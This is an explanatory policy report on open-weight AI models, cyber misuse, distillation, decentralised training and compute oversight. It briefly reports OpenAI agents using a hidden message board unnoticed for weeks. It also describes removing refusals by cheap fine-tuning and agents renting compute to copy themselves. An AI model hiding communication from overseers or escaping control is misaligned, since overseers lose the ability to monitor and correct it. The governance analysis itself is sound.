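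The company told Baptista and Chen, who reported on the launch for a news agency, that it protected against misuse by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training comes with the weights.

A delay could let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers get the model, but two weeks is short for this. On 18 August, four days into the delay, the disclosure ledger that noze examined listed 2,436 flaws. Of these, 53 were public and 2,383 were still under embargo, which gives software makers time to prepare a fix. Some makers probably finished before the end of the month, but most probably did not, and users then had to install the updates. Anthropic's Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, but they had months of exclusive access.

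The other aim was to strengthen the model. Irregular tested the version Z.AI released and got no refusals. Anthropic's high bypass rates are also from after the release. The model may have improved during the two weeks, but Z.AI has not published a before-and-after comparison, and outsiders could still easily misuse the released version.

The delay may matter more as a precedent. One observer told Baptista and Chen that it showed Chinese risk management for open weights "becoming more sophisticated". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic keep their restrictions in place indefinitely, while Z.AI's expired on a fixed date. A developer that announced a delay without a fixed end could cancel the release if the tests went badly.

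### Has the spread of these models caused serious attacks?

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, argues that attackers who run inference privately don't risk being seen, because no company receives their requests. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports a similar worry among security researchers about GLM-5.2, since users can remove its safety controls and run it without a commercial provider.

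The difference is real, but its importance depends on how many attackers were deterred by the risk of being seen. Some already avoid that risk by buying stolen accounts. Others may not care about being seen, particularly if they live where the police won't pursue them. Private inference probably matters most to careful, well-resourced attackers, who have secrets worth protecting and can pay for a server or two to run a large model.

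Lambert doubts that the danger is as great as many people say. In *The cyber risk discourse is broken* (October 2026), he saw little public evidence of serious attacks a month after GLM-5.3's release. In an earlier post, which 4o4-ai summarises, he argued that critics overlook what an attacker needs besides the weights, including computing power and tools that let a model act on other systems. Lambert has built open models himself, so he too has a stake in the debate.

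His observation counts against the prediction that releasing such a model would quickly cause a wave of visible disasters, but it is weaker evidence against slower or quieter harm. OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board for more than seven weeks before the company noticed, so a month is a short time for victims to discover an intrusion, investigate it and publish the results. Investigators also may not be able to tell which model an attacker used. If Saxe is right, the attacks that concern him would leave less evidence than attacks using a major lab's service, where the lab can search its logs.

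Attacks continued in the following weeks, including the November break-ins at Lightning AI and Fireworks. But their coming after GLM-5.3 is not evidence that the model made them possible. A stronger test would be whether attackers now exploit newly published flaws sooner than before August, or whether police find modified copies of GLM-5.3 on seized computers.

Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the updates reached users. This shows that the ability exists outside the major labs, though not that criminals have used it. Browser makers can respond by delivering updates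 faster.

Defenders use open-weight models too. Hugging Face investigated the July break-in with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt more quickly. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware group can. Delangue's argument works better for software that updates itself than for organisations with old machines and few security staff.

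As of early December 2026, the argument that open-weight models could cause serious harm is based mainly on what they can do in tests and on the loss of monitoring, rather than on a documented rise in attacks caused by them. That is enough reason to prepare, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released, even if evidence of harm appears later.

### Why the major labs stay ahead

The major labs often keep their lead even as open-weight models catch up with earlier closed ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why. Better chips and training methods reduce the cost of training a model to a given level, which has two effects.

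Suppose training a model with a certain ability costs $800 million today and the cost halves every year. After three years, a company with $100 million can afford to train one, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect. A lab that still spends $800 million at that point gets a model that would have cost $6.4 billion at the start, which they call the performance effect. Greater efficiency therefore spreads the old ability to more developers while the biggest spenders move on to new ones.

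Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, is an example of the first effect in Epoch AI's data. It scored 148 on the general index, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or eleven times as many. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, and better methods alone may not explain such a large reduction in so short a time. A developer that is catching up also benefits from knowing that a goal is achievable, and can sometimes learn from the leading models' outputs. By April, OpenAI had reached 158 with GPT-5.5.

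Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the best models.

The major labs' lead lets them, and the governments and companies they work with, see dangerous abilities early. AISI describes open-weight models' lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. With a lag of four to seven months, a company that updates its software once a year may not update at all in that time.

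The major labs' lead would shrink if extra computing stopped producing much better models. It could also matter less for particular crimes, because an attacker needs only enough ability to get past the target's defenses. A criminal breaking into a clinic that runs ten-year-old software gains little from the newest model, and an open-weight model may already work as well as a closed one for that purpose.

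## Training and adapting models outside the major labs

Besides downloading a finished model, people outside the major labs can train one from scratch, fine-tune an open-weight model, or distil a stronger model, which means training their own on its outputs. Training from scratch costs far more than fine-tuning or distillation, but those two methods depend on someone else having already built a strong model.

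### What each route costs

A standard approximation for the computation in a training run is:

calculations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about two calculations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For a mixture-of-experts model, these figures apply only to the parameters active for each token.

In a well-run training job, an H100 performs perhaps 400 trillion calculations a second, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ an hour. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. Repeating that run would take 46 million chip-hours and cost about $135 million at the late-November rent of $2.95 per chip-hour. Staff, data and failed experiments would add a great deal to that.

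Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a cheaper attempt, now under way, to train a mixture-of-experts model with 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens. The run requires about 2.5 × 10²⁴ calculations, which would cost about $5 million at the same rental price. The foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife donated the computing. Open Athena publishes its code and training logs.

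Fine-tuning costs less than pretraining because it uses far fewer tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that was pretrained on 1.1 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned for conversation on 14.8 billion. At H100 prices, the pretraining would cost about $970,000 and the fine-tuning about $13,000. Fine-tuning on ten million tokens, enough to change a model's manner or remove its refusals, would take about three chip-hours of computation. Setting up the machines would cost more than the computation, which is consistent with the cost of under $200 for undoing the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B.

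Memory can be a bigger obstacle than computation. Ordinary training stores about 16 bytes per parameter, because it keeps a gradient (the adjustment being calculated for each weight) and several running averages alongside the weights. For the 753 billion parameters of GLM-5.3, that is 12,000 GB, or the memory of 150 H100s. Most people avoid this by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on called an adapter. For a block of 8,192 × 8,192 weights, which has 67 million numbers, a typical adapter is two blocks of 8,192 × 16, with 262,000 numbers in total. The frozen 8-bit model and its adapter could fit on the same two H100 servers needed to run the model.

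Fine-tuning can also make a model more capable. GLM-5.3, for example, is better at hacking than GLM-5.2 because of extra training. Z.AI hasn't published how much computing that training took, so a similar improvement may be well beyond a hobbyist's budget.

Distillation costs about as much as fine-tuning, plus the price of the strong model's outputs. At an illustrative $25 per million tokens, a billion tokens of output would cost $25,000.

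### Why ordinary training needs fast connections

Training a model from scratch normally happens in one data centre because the chips have to exchange so much data. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. After every step, the groups average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, which keeps the copies identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating each other several times a second.

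A 10-billion-parameter model has 20 GB of gradients at 16 bits each. Sending them over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes 160 seconds. In INTELLECT-1, a training run of this size by the company Prime Intellect, each step of computing took about 23 seconds, so chips that exchanged gradients at every step would be idle seven-eighths of the time. If they exchanged data only every 100 steps, the transfer time would average 1.6 seconds a step and the chips would be computing 93% of the time.

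The problem gets worse as models get larger. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model the ordinary way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

### How DiLoCo works

Averaging less often sounds simple, but copies that train separately drift apart. DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps them together with a second layer of training:

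1. Every site starts with the same shared weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own data for many steps, often 100 to 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the shared ones. The difference sums up all the changes it made while working alone.
4. The sites average these differences and use the average to update the shared weights. Then the next round begins.

The update in its simplest form is:

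new shared weights = old shared weights − α × average difference

If α is 1, the result is the plain average of the sites' weights. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries part of the updates from previous rounds into the current one.

Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-1 in 2024. The sites alternated between about 38 minutes of computing and 8.3 minutes of synchronising, so they were computing 82% of the time. Prime Intellect had compressed the data to 8 bits, but the waits were still longer than in the simple calculation above because real sites have to receive data as well as send it, and some have slow connections.

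Lidin and colleagues compressed the data much more. From each chunk of 4,096 differences, a site sends only the 64 largest, at two bits each plus their positions. It adds whatever it didn't send to the next round's differences, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent. This reduces the data 146-fold, from 288 GB to about 2 GB for their model. Synchronising took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing.

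In all of these runs, each site needs enough memory for the whole model. Pluralis Research avoids this by dividing the model's layers into stages and giving each machine one stage. The machines compress their intermediate results about a hundredfold before passing them from stage to stage. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders with 24 GB graphics cards helped to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model this way.

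### What is lost

A longer gap between exchanges keeps the chips busier but makes the model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured this trade-off with eight copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on slow connections. The last column gives perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 20 equals the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

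| Steps between exchanges | Share of time chips are busy | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 18.65 |
| 500 | 74% | 22.67 |
| 1,000 | 85% | 28.17 |

The original DiLoCo experiments found only a small loss of quality at 500 steps, so the size of the loss depends on the set-up. It also grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

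*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) is more optimistic. It cites the same research as Epoch AI, which found that low-communication training sometimes outperforms ordinary training and improves with model size. Nobody has tested either extrapolation near frontier scale.

Machines owned by strangers are also unreliable. During the 40-day Pluralis run, they joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of computing power, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster would. Conventional clusters break down too. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, but unlike Pluralis, it could replace a broken machine with an identical one.

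A stranger may also send useless or harmful updates. In the Covenant run, software called a validator tested whether updates improved the model on a small sample of text. It also checked whether an update helped more on the text assigned to its contributor than on other text, which makes it harder to copy someone else's work.

### The largest runs so far

The table compares the main internet runs with Marin and GPT-5. The figures for Consilience, a model from Nous Research, cover its first run.

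| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Calculations | GPT-5 used | Who supplied the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 1,100 times as many | Up to 14 approved sites at once |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 230 times as many | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 140 times as many | Anyone with eight B200s; about 17 at a time, at least 70 in all |
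| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 2,100 times as many | Pluralis, plus about 60 outside machines at a time and 330 in all |
| Marin (2026, planned total) | 535 billion (23 billion active) | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 27 times as many | One donor |

Covenant-72B is the strongest of the four models trained over the internet. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, roughly level with the 65.6% scored by Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Consilience scored 24.2%, which is no better than guessing. In March 2026, anyone could already download models far better than Covenant-72B.

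Some of the larger numbers in this field don't refer to training. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) spread a 75.8-billion-parameter model across three machines to test inference, but their training experiments were tiny.

The sites were also less independent than the word "decentralised" suggests. Pluralis supplied 44 machines and outsiders supplied about 60. Pluralis ran the first and last stages of the model entirely on its own machines and had four machines in each of the five middle stages. It also ran the server that decided who could join. Pluralis could presumably assemble the full weights, since it had machines in every stage and saved regular copies of the run, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever holds them.

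The Covenant run was more open. Contributors registered on the token network Bittensor and could join or leave whenever they liked. But each contributor needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips, which few volunteers have. They all exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage service, and the validator chose which updates to use.

### Could these runs catch up?

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing behind the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing used in internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the technical problems are solvable but doubts that the organisers can gather enough chips this decade.

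Training runs in the year since then support the doubt. Twentyfold growth would have meant a run of roughly 10²⁵ calculations by the end of 2026, and neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis-8B came close to that. The most powerful active network that Epoch AI found, the one behind Covenant-72B, would have had to run continuously for more than two years to match Epoch's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-5.

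Far more computing power may be available. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, was at its peak nearly three times as powerful as that network. Bitcoin miners have spent about $30 billion on equipment, enough to buy a frontier-scale data centre. But Bitcoin pays its miners, and no AI network yet has a comparable source of income. Pluralis hopes to create one by preventing any participant from extracting the model's weights, so that people would have to pay the network to use the model.

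Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that score well, is easier to spread across many machines. Most of the work is generating attempts, and contributors only have to send back text and scores. Kryś and colleagues point out that a single Apple computer with 512 GB of memory can generate attempts with a 671-billion-parameter model. Prime Intellect used over 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with this kind of distributed reinforcement learning. Later tests suggested that INTELLECT-2 was worse than the model it started from, though distributing the work may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

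### Which governance tools would fail

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation uses several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many parties contribute machines and nobody is in charge. Distributed training can be very large. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. Even at that scale, a government that wants to inspect or stop the run can identify the company responsible.

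Decentralised training is harder to detect because the sites are small. A Covenant contributor needed only one server, which doesn't stand out in satellite images or electricity bills as a frontier data centre does. So far this has hardly mattered, since the organisers publicise their runs to attract contributors. Pluralis had a public dashboard showing where the machines were. A secret run would have to recruit contributors some other way.

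Decentralized training also threatens what Kryś and colleagues call "shutdownability", the option of stopping a dangerous model's training or use. If a system has no central operator, nobody can be ordered to stop it. They accept that no training system had reached that point in 2025, and the 2026 runs hadn't either. Pluralis could have ended its run by refusing to renew the credentials that machines needed to stay connected. Cloudflare could have disrupted the Covenant run by closing the storage accounts.

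The most realistic of their concerns is that a single company, without any volunteers, could divide a large training run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a small job. This would undermine laws that apply only above a certain amount of training compute. A run of 10²⁵ calculations would need about 3,200 H100s for 90 days and cost about $20 million. Split among ten providers, it would look like ten ordinary customers using 40 servers each. DiLoCo makes such a split practical because the parts need to communicate only occasionally. Kryś and colleagues suggested that providers could detect it by sharing information, but judged in mid-2025 that work on this was moving too slowly.

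Controls on the supply of chips are less affected, because low-communication training changes where the chips can be but requires at least as much computing. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain useful and the largest companies to stay ahead. They also see benefits in decentralised training, such as letting hospitals or companies contribute to a model without handing over their data. They think the risk would grow if the developers of open-weight models stopped publishing their weights, because people who wanted an unrestricted model would have more reason to train one together.

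### Distillation and the dispute over copying

A developer can distill a stronger model without access to its weights by sending it many prompts and training a second model to produce similar answers. Major labs do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about competitors doing it without permission.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had named seven Chinese developers and attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*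 (2026).

The US government endorsed the accusation the same month. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), names six companies, including Z.AI. According to the advisory, the companies have taken billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and distillation is the core of their development strategy.

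Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had threatened "countermeasures" if the US tried to constrain Chinese models. Both Anthropic and the agencies concede that distillation is itself a legitimate technique. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the US government regards AI as a contest with China, so both have reasons to stress how much the Chinese developers copied.

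Billions of tokens is small next to the trillions used to train a model from scratch, but large for fine-tuning. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges from February contain about 16 billion tokens, slightly more than the whole fine-tuning set for Covenant-72B. Copying on that scale could plausibly make a model much better at reasoning, writing code or using tools. It couldn't replace the base model, which the Chinese developers still had to train on their own chips. "Core" may therefore fairly describe how they caught up on particular skills, but it is too strong for the models as a whole.

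Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A developer can leave refusals out of the training data, and filters that run outside a model don't appear in its answers. But the developer can add its own safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of the plainly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, even though its maker is one of the six companies in the advisory.

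Distillation has to go through the major labs' own services, so they can resist it in a way they can't resist fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. A 90% cut to a campaign of 151 million exchanges would still leave about 15 million, roughly as many as Anthropic found alarming in February. Martindale adds that direct copying may be easier to stop than third parties selling conversations.

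Once a developer publishes the weights of a distilled model, others can distil it again on their own chips, where the original lab's defences don't apply.

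## Checking who rents compute and what they run

A lab can ban an account that copies its model, but it can't stop anyone from running or adapting a published model on rented chips. The company renting out the chips may be the only other business that deals with the customer. Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for such companies. As securers, they would protect the models and data on their machines from theft. As record keepers, they would log how much computing each customer uses, helping investigators trace an incident to a person. As verifiers, they would check who customers are and whether certain claims about their work are true, such as whether a model has a legally required licence. As enforcers, they would turn away or cut off customers who break the rules.

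Airlines already follow security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to board some people on behalf of governments. Most compute providers do some of these things for their own reasons, since they need billing records to get paid and want to be able to close abusive accounts. Their security varies widely, as the SemiAnalysis tests showed. They do the least to verify customers, often requiring only a payment method from new ones.

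### How a know-your-customer scheme would work

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to verify who a customer is, and sometimes what the service is for, before providing it. Banks must do this to prevent money laundering. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require compute providers to run these checks, but only on customers who use enough computing to train a frontier model.

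The provider would first establish who the customer is. For a company, that means proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and a list of directors. The provider would also identify the beneficial owners, the people who really control the company, so that a customer couldn't hide behind a shell company. It would record their home addresses, dates of birth and government ID numbers. US financial rules count anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it as a beneficial owner. The provider would check the details against government registries and ask in general terms what the computing is for.

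The next step is to add up what the customer uses. Clouds charge by the chip-hour, so the provider already has most of the figures:

total calculations = chip-hours × calculations per chip-hour

A threshold of 10²⁶ calculations equals about 69 million chip-hours at the rate given earlier for an H100, about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ calculations an hour. A customer with 10,000 H100s uses 240,000 chip-hours a day and would cross the threshold after about 290 days. A warning at 80% would give the provider almost two months to finish its checks. The total is only an estimate, because billing records show how long the customer had the chips but not how many calculations they did. A provider that assumed every chip ran at full speed would estimate that the same customer crossed the threshold after about four months.

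The government would also define high-risk profiles, and providers would have to report customers who match them. Egan and Heim suggest, for example, flagging customers who are on a sanctions list, have unclear funding, or ask for far more computing power than the current leading models need. The provider could then refuse the order or cut off a customer already using its machines. The ability to cut off access is an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a seller can't switch off a chip it has already shipped.

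Egan and Heim also saw the checks as a way to make an AI agent prove that it was a legal entity before it could rent machines for copies of itself. That would be an obstacle in Sutskever's scenario, though agents that can break into a company's systems might be able to steal an identity. A group that needed only a few hundred chips would also stay far below the threshold.

### Split orders, small firms and stored passports

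Banks in the US have to report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split a large deposit into several small ones. A developer could similarly divide a run of 10²⁶ calculations equally among ten computing providers, and each would see only a tenth of the threshold.

Egan and Heim want providers to share information to catch developers who split their rentals among several providers to stay under the threshold, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Providers could instead report each customer's chip-hours to a government agency, which would add them up. With records of beneficial owners, the agency could count ten shell companies with the same owner as one customer. But it would need data on many customers far below the threshold, and it couldn't see what a developer rented from providers in countries outside the scheme.

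Banks' experience suggests that such rules do little without penalties. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports and more attempts at evasion.

Compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They expect much lower costs for computing because the scheme would cover only a few large providers and their biggest customers. A company with 1,000 H100s, for example, would be exempt because it would need nearly eight years at full capacity to perform 10²⁶ calculations. This exemption spares small firms the cost, but it also excludes many of the providers least able to spot a bad customer.

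If the threshold for identity checks were lower, their cost would matter more. Someone who rents one H100 for four hours pays about $12. If a check cost the provider $5, it would take a large share of that revenue. A hyperscaler could absorb this cost more easily than a new company could.

The effect on privacy depends on the type of check. A provider can count chip-hours without access to a customer's code or data. Verifying what the customer uses the machines for is harder, and Egan and Heim suggest comparing the stated purpose with the number of chips and how the customer wants them connected. Keeping identity files also creates a risk, because a security flaw like the faulty dashboard key could expose the home addresses and ID numbers a provider would hold.

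### What US law requires of providers

No general US rule appears to require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to write one for foreign customers. Providers would have had to identify these customers and report any who trained highly capable models. The department published a proposed rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

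After the 2023 order was revoked, the department could have finished the proposal's identity checks, because they also had a basis in an order Trump signed in January 2021. It doesn't seem to have done so. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still described know-your-customer checks for cloud providers as a proposal in June 2026. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls the 2023 order a "functional precedent" for such checks, which is generous because the proposed rule never bound any provider.

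A narrower requirement took effect in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, changed its policy on chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. BIS used to presume it would refuse applications to export these chips from the US to China and Macau, but now reviews them case by case. To qualify for this review, an exporter must meet several conditions, some of which concern the recipient's own customers.

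The rule's introduction, published in the Federal Register (2026), is stricter than the binding text. According to the introduction, the company receiving the chips will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep prohibited parties from using them remotely. The binding text only requires the exporter to obtain a description of the procedures and send it to BIS. It doesn't define what makes a check rigorous, list the documents a recipient should ask for, or require anyone to count chip-hours.

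The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. A Chinese cloud company might have thousands of such customers, and the rule sets no schedule for updating the list. If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the recipient will keep out military users and other prohibited parties.

The recipient and its cloud customers need BIS's permission to transfer weights trained on the chips to end users the exporter did not disclose. The rule doesn't mention open weights, but read literally, it could prevent a developer from publishing an open-weight model it trained on rented H200s.

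BIS says it will routinely verify relevant parts of these certifications. But much of the information passes from the recipient to the exporter and then to BIS, and both companies want the sale to go through. The rule also covers only one group of exports. It does not address an American marketplace renting a server to an anonymous customer, and the same is probably true of most export controls, including the November 2026 rule on remote access.

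### Laws and bills aimed at developers

The EU AI Act's extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents, apply to developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. They cover a hyperscaler that trains such a model, but not a company that only rents out chips.

US state laws take a similar approach. The main ones that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* names are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around rules that require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's legislature had earlier gone further with SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train the most powerful models, and to be able to shut down their work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in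 September 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, left those duties out.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major frontier AI proposals that members of Congress were considering in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

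| Proposal | Sponsors | Main duty on developers | Duty on companies that only rent out chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan | Independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | None described |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | Government approval before releasing an advanced model | None described |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the company, binding safety standards and liability for unintended actions by models | None described |

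A compute provider would normally fall outside the FRONTIER Act because of how the act defines a frontier developer. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), published by Trahan's office and covering the July version, gives the definition as an entity that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later substantial modifications. A cloud company that supplies the chips for someone else's run has not trained a model in this sense. The detailed texts of the other two proposals could still contain smaller duties for providers, but Hashim and colleagues mention none among the main provisions.

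The SAFE AI Act might involve providers indirectly. It would let CAISI require developers to set limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development, and compute is the easiest input to measure. CAISI would probably want the cloud company's records to check whether a developer was keeping to such a limit. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

The U.S. Congress has considered direct duties before. A 2023–24 bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, and one section covered oversight of frontier models, chips and rented infrastructure. The 2026 proposals are stronger in other ways, but they focus on the few companies that build the most powerful models. They would do little about a customer who downloads such a model after its release.

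### Why training thresholds miss inference

A person can misuse a finished model without doing a training run. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the thresholds in the EU AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary approach, and finds that none creates a duty tied to inference.

A customer who continuously rented the 16 H100s needed to run GLM-5.3 would take almost 500 years to use as many chip-hours as a training run of 10²⁶ calculations. A customer renting the 320 H100s in the earlier example of a thousand simultaneous users would take about 25 years. A scheme that checks only customers whose use approaches a training threshold would never check either customer.

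Thresholds are also based on the assumption that the amount of training determines what a model can do. Goemans and colleagues describe three ways people can get more out of a model after training: giving it more compute for each answer, connecting it to tools and other software, and combining it with something its developer didn't have, such as classified data.

Extra computing lets a model reason longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. Goemans and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own answers. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. In a hypothetical example from Ansari's September paper, an ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations of training in a model that answers in one go might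 take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts. The second model would be far below every compute threshold in force.

Software built around a model can have a similar effect. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first system of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. Once people know how to build such a system, they can copy the design cheaply.

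Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the best-known examples of these gains used models at or near the frontier, so the underlying model still matters a great deal. They want other checks to supplement rules about models, not replace them. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and a model developer has an interest in shifting some of the responsibility elsewhere. But Google also owns one of the largest clouds and would have to carry out many of the new checks. A training threshold is still an easy way to identify the few developers that governments most need to watch, though it is a poor way to find dangerous users.

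Applying KYC to inference would mean checking customers who rent as few as one or two servers. That would include a large part of the ordinary market, such as LlamaIndex and other companies that fine-tune open-weight models on their own data. It would also bring back the costs and privacy problems that Egan and Heim avoided by setting a high threshold. Inference hosts would have a different problem, because their customers send huge numbers of small requests, many generated by other software.

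In a September paper, Ansari is fairly optimistic about the tools that hosts and other companies could use. Of 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, 15 build on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. But commercial use doesn't show that the technology works against someone trying to evade it. Ansari found no method adequate against a state with strong technical skills that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning also removes the protections inside a model, though a host's outside controls can survive it. The ratings cover major commercial providers, so they have little bearing on a small host and none on a model on a home computer.

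### Usage records and workload classifiers

Providers can use several technical checks to learn more than a customer's name. The table compares four of them, using the maturity ratings in Ansari's April paper.

| Check | What it can detect | Measured accuracy | Maturity | Tested against deliberate evasion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records | How many chips a customer uses, for how long and how they are connected | No figure for inferring the purpose | In use | No |
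| Workload classifier | Whether a job is AI training | 95% across ten types of model | Usable if customers cooperate | Not systematically |
| Chip location | How far a chip can be from a known server | No measured figure | Two to three years for software versions, longer for tamper-resistant hardware | Only in theory |
| Attestation | Which approved software a chip is running | No figure for checking AI rules | On sale for cloud security, but needs more research for regulation | Yes, and researchers have broken several older versions |

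Usage records are the most mature way to check what customers run because providers need them for billing. They can show that a customer has connected thousands of chips with a fast network, which suggests large-scale training. Electricity use can be measured from outside the building and can support the same conclusion. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average during training. But climate simulations and other heavy computing also use a lot of power for long periods, and nobody has published how often a power-based check would mistake them for AI training.

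A workload classifier is a program that learns to recognise types of computing from signals such as power use, network traffic and how busy each chip's memory is. It doesn't read the customer's code or data. The 95% result comes from a research data set of jobs on an MIT supercomputer, whose users had no reason to hide what they were doing.

Even a classifier that correctly labels 95% of both training runs and other jobs could overwhelm a provider with false alarms. Suppose the provider runs 10,000 jobs, ten of which are large training runs that a regulator wants to know about. The classifier would flag nine or ten of those runs and about 500 other jobs, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. The provider could remove most of the false alarms by first using its billing records to exclude customers with few chips. This makes the classifier much more useful as a second check on large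 customers than for screening every job.

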